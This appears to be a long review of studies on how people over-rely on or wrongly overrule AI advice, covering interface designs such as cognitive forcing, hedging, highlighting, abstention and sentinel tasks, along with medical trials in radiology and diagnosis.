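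Experts can be wrong even about problems they set themselves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed at first to have failed several. When the physicists who had supplied those problems rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and the corrected solutions matched the AI's. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

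If the physicists had trusted their first solutions, they would have rejected correct answers from the AI. Instead, they rechecked their own work when the AI disagreed, which is sensible if the AI is rarely wrong. But this wouldn't catch a mistake that a physicist and the AI both made, because their answers would match and nobody would have a reason to recheck.

Faulty answer keys can also make over-reliance look more common than it is. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, and found that the answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. An experiment that used this key might count people as over-relying when they accepted a correct answer. As systems improve, a growing share of their apparent errors may come from faulty keys, so researchers will need better ones to measure over-reliance.

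### Leaving the confident cases to the system

If people do harm by overruling a system that is probably right, an organization could let it decide those cases alone and send people only the doubtful ones. Agarwal and colleagues worked out where to draw the line for checking whether statements were true or false. Their AI gave each statement a probability *x* of being true, which they had adjusted to match how often such statements really were true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The researchers then measured *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people classified correctly when they saw that probability. The rule is to automate a case when

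$$\max(x,\,1-x) > V(x)$$

and otherwise to give it to a person.

When the AI put the probability at 50%, it could do no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time. When it put the probability at 81%, people were right about 79% of the time and would have done slightly better by following it. The lines crossed at 33% and 69%, so people should decide the statements in between. The researchers tested this split with new participants and the older model GPT-4o, then predicted the results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access:

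| Who decides | GPT-4o, measured | GPT-5.6 Sol, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 73.3% right | 86.4% right |
| People decide every case, with AI advice | 72.3% right | 83.0% right |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | 74.9% right | 86.7% right |

With GPT-4o, the split beat both alternatives. Its accuracy was almost as high, at 74.7%, when people didn't see the AI's probability for the doubtful statements. An organization could therefore hide it there, which would prevent over-reliance on it for those statements and barely reduce accuracy.

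With the newer model, people would decide 13.9% of statements, and the gain over full automation would shrink to three or four right answers per 1,000 statements. Having people decide every statement would produce 34 fewer right answers per 1,000 than leaving them all to the AI. These predictions assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to the older one's. The participants were members of the public, so professional fact-checkers might add more.

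The recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model would gain nothing from this rule, because he already follows clear scores and checks the doubtful ones. It helps real people because they interfere in cases they should leave alone. It may also help them stay alert, because they no longer have to search for one error among a hundred right answers. They review only the doubtful statements, and the AI alone would get at least three in ten of those wrong. In Wharton's account, Moehring similarly favors automating the decisions the AI is confident about so that people can concentrate on harder ones.

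### When the average is the wrong guide

Sending doubtful cases to people catches the system's errors only if its confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. When the model in Xu and colleagues' experiment had to spot deceptive behavior, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On one set of transcripts, it was wrong about 40% of the time and still highly confident. Gor and colleagues likewise found that when players and AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was almost useless for telling who was right.

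An organization can adjust a system's confidence using past cases with known answers, as Agarwal and colleagues did. But the adjustment may fail when new cases differ from the old ones, and it can't help if right and wrong answers have the same confidence. Even well-calibrated confidence leaves some errors among the automated cases. By a rough calculation from the predictions for GPT-5.6 Sol, well over half of the remaining errors would be in statements no person had looked at, though some would count as errors only because the label was wrong. The organization would have to check a random sample of the automated cases to estimate how many errors they contained.

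Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. The reviewer who catches 80 errors and overturns 99 right answers raises the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 119. But if the errors caught are on average more than about 1.24 times as harmful as the errors introduced, the review still reduces total harm. This is why the father can leave the biscuits on the shelf if he merely suspects nuts, even though the app is probably right. If he is wrong, he has to find another snack, but if the app is wrong, his daughter may end up in the hospital. Radpour makes the same argument about laboratories, where a false alarm wastes time and a missed hazard can cause an explosion.

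High stakes aren't always a reason to trust the reviewer over the system, though. If the app beeps and the father wrongly dismisses the warning, his mistake is the dangerous one. A sensible rule would be to reject any packet that either he or the app suspects, so he would defer to every warning but could still reject a packet the app had passed. This only works where one kind of mistake is clearly worse. It wouldn't suit a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, who can do serious harm either way.

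Some decisions also need a person who can answer for them. Vaccaro and colleagues note that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation, and Agarwal and colleagues accept that society may want people to make the final decision. Advice is still useful in that case. Keeping the fact-checkers in charge was less accurate than the split, but they were right 72.3% of the time when they saw the AI's probability and 68.9% when they didn't.

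But a person can sign off on a case without judging it. Someone who approves hundreds of decisions a day from a system that is nearly always right may take the blame for its errors without any real chance of catching them. The organization could instead take responsibility for choosing the system, for deciding which cases the system handles alone, and for the results. It would also have to let people challenge decisions, since a refused loan applicant may reasonably want a person to review the case, even if that person is more likely than the system to get it wrong.

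## Which design changes make people catch more wrong advice?

Someone who approves hundreds of answers a day will catch few errors if every answer looks equally finished. Designers can make people think before they accept an answer, make its errors easier to see, or reward people for finding them. Each change also affects how people treat right advice. If a system is wrong in a share *p* of cases,

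$$\text{gain in right decisions} = p \times \text{extra wrong advice corrected} - (1-p) \times \text{extra right advice spoiled}.$$

A design that helps people correct more of the wrong advice can also make them reject more of the right advice, and whether it helps overall depends on how often the system is wrong. If the system is wrong half the time, the design breaks even when these two shares rise equally. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, the share of wrong advice corrected has to rise by 99 percentage points for every point of right advice rejected. Most experiments on these designs use systems that are wrong 20% to 50% of the time, so they make extra caution look more useful than it would be with an excellent system.

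### Making people think first

**Cognitive forcing** designs make people think before they can accept advice. The nut-detecting app, for example, could ask the father what he sees on the label before it gives its verdict. People who have already formed a view should notice when the advice conflicts with it. Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for much the same reason.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with ordinary ones in a study of 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested a swap, but it overlooked the right ingredient in a quarter of the questions. The ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs required participants either to answer first, to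 click a button to see the suggestion, or to wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People who had no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy. The three forcing designs worked about equally well.

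Over all questions, however, forcing made no significant difference. People picked the right ingredient 56% of the time with the ordinary designs and 57% with forcing. We can estimate from these rounded averages that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. If that estimate is correct, forcing helps only when the system is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. If the effects were the same with a system that is wrong 1% of the time, people would make nearly five fewer right decisions per hundred with forcing, though they might react differently to a better system.

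Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that picks an interface by user ratings may pick the wrong one. The benefit was clearest for people who enjoy hard thinking. The rate at which they followed the AI's wrong ingredient suggestions fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance.

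### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Many experiments have found that explanations don't help people catch errors, even though an explanation gives them something to check besides the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this is because people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. If so, an explanation should help only when checking it is much easier than solving the problem from scratch.

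Researchers tested whether people catch more wrong advice when they can see an AI's route through a maze. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI named the correct one 80% of the time. Of 340 participants, half saw only the exit the AI named, and the other half also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the exit was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

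In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference. In the largest, at 50 squares by 50, people who saw it followed wrong advice less often. They also chose the right exit more often overall, so they gained more by rejecting wrong advice than they lost by rejecting any right advice. Another 170 people got the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". They followed wrong advice about as often as people who got no explanation. Checking the list took much more work than checking the line.

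The mazes were a favorable test of explanations, because every wrong explanation contained a visible flaw. When a chatbot gets a fact wrong, its explanation may be consistent with the mistake. An explanation is more useful when it lets the user check the answer easily. For example, a user can spot a missing invoice if a tax program shows which figures it added up, but probably not if it only explains why the total is reasonable.

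Explanations are especially difficult to design for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use an agent that browses the web and lists everything it does. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Participants found the list of steps long and repetitive.

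In later tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. These samples are too small to settle much, but they suggest that a tidy account of the agent's work can reassure people without helping them check it.

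### Putting the evidence beside the answer

A system can also show the material its answer is based on. The father's app could enlarge the ingredient list on the label so that he could read "almond flour" without his glasses. This makes the answer easier to check, and it doesn't require the system to detect its own error.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two documents they could open on the same page. Some also got a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

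Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, so they could partly tell them apart. Written explanations made no significant difference to either figure. But every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. Turning down a right verdict also did less harm than in most experiments, because it only meant asking for more research.

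The clearest finding is that people opened the evidence more often when it wasn't behind links to other sites. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked such links. The comparison is loose, since participants in the newer experiment had been told to evaluate the AI, but it fits the idea that even a small effort deters people from checking.

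Written explanations made people less likely to open all the documents: 55% to 57% of those who had an explanation did so, compared with 83% of those who had none. That did no measurable harm here, but it could if the explanation misrepresents the documents.

Evidence can mislead too. The researchers removed the sources' names, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability. If a system selects only documents that support its mistake, reading them will make the mistake more convincing. So designers also need to show people where evidence comes from and what contradicts it.

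### Does it help if the system admits doubt?

A chatbot can warn people in words that an answer may be wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight, and everyone could search the web. One group saw plain answers. For two other groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

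First-person hedges raised the share of right final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that people accepted about two-thirds of the AI's wrong answers when it didn't hedge and about half when it hedged in the first person. They showed no sign of rejecting more right answers. The average time per question hardly changed. However, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again. People without the AI did best, with 74.2% right, because nearly all of them searched the web.

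The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. People who saw first-person hedges were about as accurate on the answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on those with one (75.7%). The hedges seem to have made them warier of the whole system. That was useful because the system was wrong half the time, but with a system that is right 99% of the time, most of the extra checking would be wasted. Hedges that match the system's real uncertainty should work better, because people can use them to decide which answers to check.

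Kim and colleagues found little sign of the extra trust that OpenAI feared people would place in a cautious-sounding model. People who saw first-person hedges in some answers agreed with 79.5% of the unhedged ones, compared with 80.9% for people who never saw a hedge. Agreement was slightly higher, at 84.7%, among people who saw impersonal hedges, but they were no more confident in those answers than people who never saw a hedge. The study's eight questions may have been too few for extra trust to develop.

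### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A warning about a whole answer still leaves people to find the mistake. Highlighting narrows the search by coloring the words or numbers with the lowest confidence scores. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested highlighting in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* by asking people which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length.

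In a first experiment with 90 people, those with an AI search tool took 1.6 minutes per question, compared with 3.4 minutes for those with an ordinary search engine, and were about as accurate on easy questions. But the tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car. On that question, 47% of the people using the tool were right, compared with 93% of those using the search engine.

In a second experiment, 120 people used an AI search tool. Some saw a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and others also saw the more probable numbers in green. On the question where the tool tended to be wrong, 26% of people without highlighting chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colors. Accuracy on the two easy questions was high in every group, so highlighting led people to reject little or no correct advice.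 People who saw highlighting spent some extra time, mostly on a second search.

These results show what highlighting can do under favorable conditions. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one on the difficult question. The red numbers therefore tended to be wrong, and searching again tended to bring up the right ones. Outside the experiment, a model can be wrong with high confidence and may repeat the mistake when someone asks again. The experiment also used GPT-3, which was already old at the time.

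### Three designs compared

Highlighting did less well in an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photos of jars filled with chickpeas or jellybeans, whose number they had to estimate. Everyone answered first, saw advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong, and answered again. The advice came in one of four forms:

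- plain advice
- the same advice with a reminder to verify it
- the same advice with the less probable words in red or pink
- an argument or calculation that stopped short of stating the answer, which the researchers call an implicit answer

The implicit answer is a newer kind of cognitive forcing, because people have to work out what the advice recommends. All participants had already answered once, which is a simpler kind of forcing, so the experiment shows what each design adds to that.

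On the logic questions, highlighting and implicit answers made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. They also seemed to make people follow right advice less often, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the reminder improved the balance, with people accepting wrong advice less often and right advice more often. On the jar task, no design improved the balance. None of the three significantly improved final accuracy in either task. After seeing the advice, people answered 46.1% of the logic questions correctly. They could have reached 62.1% by always siding with whichever was right, their own answer or the advice.

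Implicit answers took significantly more time, and highlighting lowered people's opinion of the advice. The reminder had almost no such drawbacks, but its benefit needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because each person answered only two logic questions and the benefit did not appear with the jars. Since the reminder appears under every answer, it also doesn't indicate which answer to doubt. Bo and colleagues expect it to lose its effect as people get used to it.

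The two highlighting experiments may have had different results because the colors meant different things. Spatharioti and colleagues colored only measurements, so red marked a fact that people could look up. Bo and colleagues colored improbable words anywhere in an argument, and a word can be improbable because a synonym would have fit equally well, even if the argument contains no mistake there.

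### When the system declines to answer

**Abstention** means the system gives no advice when it is too uncertain. People then have fewer wrong answers to catch, but must decide the difficult cases themselves. They may also trust the remaining advice more, which would make them more likely to miss its errors.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when an AI sometimes withholds advice. In the experiment, 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions, answering each one before seeing any advice from the AI. Some got advice every time. Others read that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and they saw "No advice available" on two decisions that the researchers had chosen at random. The researchers then compared the groups on the last two decisions, where everyone got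 advice.

Letting the AI sometimes abstain raised the share of advice accepted from 38.2% to 53.3% among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest. They also found the task less mentally demanding. Among the other participants, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be chance.

Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts from losing patience with the AI. When their first decision was wrong, those who got advice every time accepted 56.7% of it early on and 41.4% later. Those whose AI sometimes abstained accepted 60.6% early on and 67.2% later. This second group was not detectably more confident in the AI's recommendations, so there is again little evidence that people trust a cautious system more.

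Even so, a wrong answer does the same damage whether people accept it out of trust or greater patience. All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it was harmless. These results don't show whether the self-rated experts would have accepted more wrong advice too. Abstention may make professionals less likely to ignore good advice, but it is unproven as a way to get people to catch errors.

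Having the system withhold advice in doubtful cases helps only if people do better without it. Suppose the system would be wrong in 30 of 100 such cases. If people accept all the right advice and correct half of the wrong advice, they make 15 wrong decisions. If the system abstains, they have to get more than 85 of these difficult cases right on their own to do better. An organization that can't expect that should send the cases to a specialist, or give people the time and sources to look up the answer.

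### Sentinel tasks

Unlike these designs, a **sentinel task** gives people a stronger reason to check, by inserting a case with a known answer and deliberately wrong advice. Airports have long used a similar method to test baggage screeners. Software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener finds out afterwards that the threat was artificial. Screeners therefore see threats more often than they really occur, get feedback and know that someone is measuring their performance. Frequent targets with feedback also worked in Wolfe and colleagues' search experiments.

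Yin and colleagues worked out how an employer could use sentinels with AI advice:

1. The employer picks a small share of tasks at random, makes the AI give a wrong answer to each and keeps a record of the right one.
2. Workers know how common these tasks are, but can't tell which ones they are.
3. Workers decide how carefully to check, and review all the tasks.
4. The employer pays a bonus for each sentinel that a worker gets right, and leaves the sentinels out of the final results.

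In the simple model from earlier, a worker's effort *e* is also the chance of catching an error. If the share of sentinels is *ρ* and the bonus is *b*, a little more effort raises the expected bonus by *ρ* × *b* and costs *e*. The worker stops where these are equal:

$$e = \rho \times b.$$

With sentinels in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 16, effort is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, so workers catch 80% of errors. The bonus costs the employer an average of 0.05 × 16 × 0.8 = 0.64 per task. Effort doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate, so it stays at 0.8 however good the system gets. With the 99% system, pay for accuracy had to reach 80 per right output to get the same effort.

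This result assumes ideal workers who don't mind risk. Yin and colleagues tested the method on survey and protein data, but they simulated the workers with the same formula, so real people may follow it less closely. The employer also has to pay for preparing the sentinels.

The model also leaves out under-reliance, because in it effort never turns a right answer into a wrong one. In practice, a worker who is paid only for catching planted errors has little to lose by rejecting right advice. The employer could counter this by adding cases where the advice is known to be right and paying workers for accepting it.

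### The danger of planting errors in live work

If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and workers catch 80% of these errors, the ones they miss amount to 1% of all tasks. If the system is wrong 1% of the time and workers catch its errors at the same rate, its uncaught errors amount to about 0.2% of tasks. Unless the employer removes the missed planted errors, they will outnumber the system's own uncaught errors by about five to one.

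When an airport tests screeners with fake images of guns, harm is easy to prevent because there is no gun in the bag. But if a hospital planted a false diagnosis in a real patient's record, a nurse might act on it before anyone corrected it. Old cases with known outcomes would be safer, kept in a separate system that can't order drugs or send letters. These cases must still look current, or staff will learn to recognize them and check nothing else.

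Staff might also mistake a real error for a test and not report it. It would help if they reported every error in the same way and learned only afterwards whether someone had planted it. Employers should tell staff that tests take place, since secret tests could make them distrust both the system and their managers. Yin and colleagues likewise call for transparent policies and fair wages. As a gentler alternative, they suggest adding real tasks that the AI is known to get wrong. This avoids falsifying answers, but the added tasks may be unusual, and workers might learn to spot them.

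### Errors in predictable places

Sentinels keep people looking for errors that could be anywhere, but checking is much more efficient when people know where to look. Suppose an insurer's AI reads 10,000 claim forms and gets 100 wrong, and staff have time to check 500. If the errors are spread evenly, staff will find about five and miss the other 95. If staff know that all the errors are in 500 handwritten forms, they can check those and catch all 100, assuming they check accurately.

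A less accurate system can be safer. One that misread 200 forms, all handwritten, would leave no uncaught errors, compared with 95 for the system that misread 100 forms at random. This is a better reason to prefer a 98% accurate system to a 99% accurate one than the hope that more errors will keep people alert.

Chatbots make such boundaries hard to see. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a chatbot's versatility can make it seem competent at everything, which hides its weaknesses in particular fields. A chatbot might write excellent letters and poor contracts in the same polished style. Its developer could restrict it to tasks it does reliably, or direct certain requests to a person.

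People have to be able to recognize the weakness before they know the right answer. They can see that a form is handwritten, for example, but they can't yet tell whether the AI has misread it. The weakness also has to affect the same kind of case after the developer updates the system. People will probably stop checking other cases, so if ten of the insurer's 100 errors were in printed forms, all ten would get through. That is still far better than 95, but the insurer should check a small random sample of printed forms to find out if errors there are increasing.

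### Why not make the system worse on purpose?

The experiments offer little evidence that an employer could reduce harm by deliberately making a system less accurate to keep its users careful. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and its users miss half of its errors, letting it be wrong 5% of the time reduces harm per use only if users then miss fewer than 10% of its errors. That is a bigger improvement than in the baggage search experiment described earlier, where making targets 50 times as common cut the miss rate only to a quarter of its previous level.

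Sentinels serve the same purpose as degrading the system but do less damage, because the employer knows where the planted errors are and can remove them, unlike a degraded system's extra errors. In Yin and colleagues' model, an employer who degrades the system to 95% accuracy has to offer 16 per right output to keep effort at 0.8. That costs an average of 15.84 per task and leaves an uncaught error in 1% of tasks. An employer who keeps the 99% system and uses sentinels pays 0.64 per task in bonuses and leaves an uncaught error in 0.2% of ordinary tasks.

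Degrading the system also gives people worse advice when they would have been right to follow it. They may then stop trusting the system altogether, as Bainbridge warned about industrial plants. Deliberate errors belong in training exercises and controlled tests, where no decision depends on them.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Main costs and doubts |
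|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | Wrong ingredient followed 48% of the time instead of 64% | Probably a small loss; no overall gain in accuracy | Extra time; people find it more complex |
| Explanation that is easy to check (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Fewer errors followed in large mazes only | Overall accuracy rose in large mazes | Wrong explanations had a visible flaw |
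| Evidence beside the answer (Warren and colleagues) | 36% of wrong verdicts used | 73% of right verdicts used | Reading time; no comparison group without evidence |
| First-person hedges (Kim and colleagues) | Right final answers rose from 63.9% to 72.8%, mostly because people followed fewer errors | No sign of a loss | Less willingness to use the system, which was wrong half the time |
| Highlighted numbers (Spatharioti and colleagues) | Right choices rose from 26% to between 53% and 58% where the tool tended to be wrong | Little or no loss | Some extra time; flags were arranged to match errors |
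| Reminder to verify (Bo and colleagues) | Fewer errors followed on logic questions | More right advice followed on logic questions | Very cheap; no better balance on the jars and may wear off |
| Implicit answer (Bo and colleagues) | Fewer errors followed | Possible loss | Significantly more time |
| Abstention (Wolczynski and colleagues) | Not tested | Acceptance rose from 38.2% to 53.3% among self-rated experts | People decide difficult cases alone |
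| Sentinel tasks (Yin and colleagues) | 80% of errors caught in the example, whatever the error rate | Left out of the model | 0.64 per task in bonuses, plus preparation; planted errors may escape |
| Predictable weaknesses | All errors caught in the insurer example | Little loss if people check only the weak area | Errors outside the known area go unchecked |
| Deliberate degradation | Higher catch rate possible, but more errors to catch | Less right advice to follow | Real errors that nobody can remove in advance |

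## How does over-reliance arise in medicine, and which safeguards work there?

Most experiments on these designs tested members of the public, who had little at stake. Wrong advice also misleads doctors, even though they have years of training and more to lose from a mistake.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists chose the right category, with group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair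 Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023):

| Radiologists | Number | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop in accuracy may overstate the AI's influence. Some radiologists who chose a wrong category may not have chosen the one the AI suggested. Diagnostic Imaging also notes that nobody read the images without AI. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, radiologists would have done worse on them anyway. They also rejected some correct suggestions, since every group chose the wrong category for nearly a fifth of the images where the AI was right.

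In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that an error rate of 30% is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. With that error rate, the inexperienced radiologists rated roughly 62% of the 40 images correctly. If they had responded in the same way to a system that was wrong 5% of the time, they would have got about 77% right, and 76% even if they had caught none of its errors.

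The experiment shows that radiologists can miss most of a system's errors, but it doesn't show how much harm a real system would do. They might miss an even larger share of a better system's errors, since they would see them less often.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both ways. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the results suggest that experience protects people better when the error is a false alarm they know how to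 recognize.

These were errors of commission. An AI can also cause errors of omission by failing to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of such cases. Readers typically found 71% of the cancers on their own and 39% with the AI, and they spent less time looking at the cancers when they had the AI. Sánchez adds that the study had only ten readers, and that the researchers deliberately included many cases where the AI was wrong.

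The effect of such a loss depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. If it misses 10% of them, a fall of 32 percentage points in detection of those cancers would lower overall detection by 3.2 points. The AI would offset this by raising detection of the other 90% by about 3.6 points.

Replacing the AI with a colleague wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

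### A screening program that did better with AI

In the largest trial of AI in breast screening, screening with AI detected more cancers than ordinary screening, without more false alarms. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one or the other, and Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026.

In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the AI's marks on suspicious areas. A radiologist therefore still read every mammogram, and the AI's score mainly determined which ones got a second reader.

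If a tenth of mammograms score 10, a hundred women need 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. The trial measured a reduction of 44%. The other results, as Sánchez reports them, were:

| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
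| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The closest measure of missed cancers is the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, although some of these probably grew after the mammogram. That rate was 12% lower with AI. The difference could be chance, but a large increase in missed cancers is unlikely. Low AI scores may still have led some radiologists to overlook cancers, which the trial didn't measure. If so, the AI helped them find more cancers than it caused them to miss.

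The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is less certain to benefit patients. These percentages are the share of all cancers found at or between screenings that were found at screening, so the figure rises even if some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure how many such cancers there were, or whether fewer women died.

The Swedish results differ so much from those of Dratsch and colleagues partly because the Swedish AI was real and made far fewer errors. It may also have helped that radiologists could check a mark on an image in seconds by looking at that spot. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most with limited tasks like this, where checking takes little effort, and less with open-ended diagnosis, where checking an answer can take as much thought as finding it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

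### When doctors consult a language model

Doctors usually want a chatbot for open-ended diagnosis, but a good one doesn't always help them. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% for their reasoning, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't measure the cause.

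A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested what happens when the advice is bad. It gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. One group was offered ChatGPT's original recommendations, and the other was offered a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group did so.

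Doctors with the original recommendations scored 84.9% for their reasoning, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large. The first group's leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, and the second group's was right 76.1% of the time.

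So doctors who have taken a course on AI can still be misled by its errors. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor in it had taken the course. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better by ignoring a chatbot that was wrong half the time.

#### Does an explanation help?

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. Some had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a plain diagnosis, a list of the five likeliest diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table gives ranges where the figures differed according to whether the explanation was sound:

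| | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists followed it when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed it when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice errors. Radiologists who saw it did follow wrong advice less often than those who saw the list of five, but about as often as those who saw a plain diagnosis. Its advantage over the plain diagnosis seems to come from the AI being right more often and radiologists accepting more of its right answers.

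The advantage over the plain diagnosis remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right. It was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, but this narrower analysis left out many of the cases where the AI's help mattered most. Either way, the list of five looks risky. The researchers suggest that a list can seem complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. The list contained the right diagnosis 80% of the time, so many radiologists who followed a wrong first suggestion had the right answer lower on the same list.

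#### An assistant that listens to the consultation

Doctors often need advice while they are still talking to the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to the conversation and suggests diagnoses, questions and examinations. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, 140 of them with the assistant. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

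Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, these included the correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. But the doctors without it could not look anything up, so the comparison favors the assistant. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the assistant.

When doctors could see the assistant's suggestions and its main one was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. In the other consultations, the assistant ran in the background and doctors couldn't see its suggestions, yet their first diagnosis still matched its wrong main suggestion 38.8% of the time. So the doctors would have made most of these mistakes anyway. The difference of 17 points could reflect over-reliance, but it could also be chance (*p* = 0.09).

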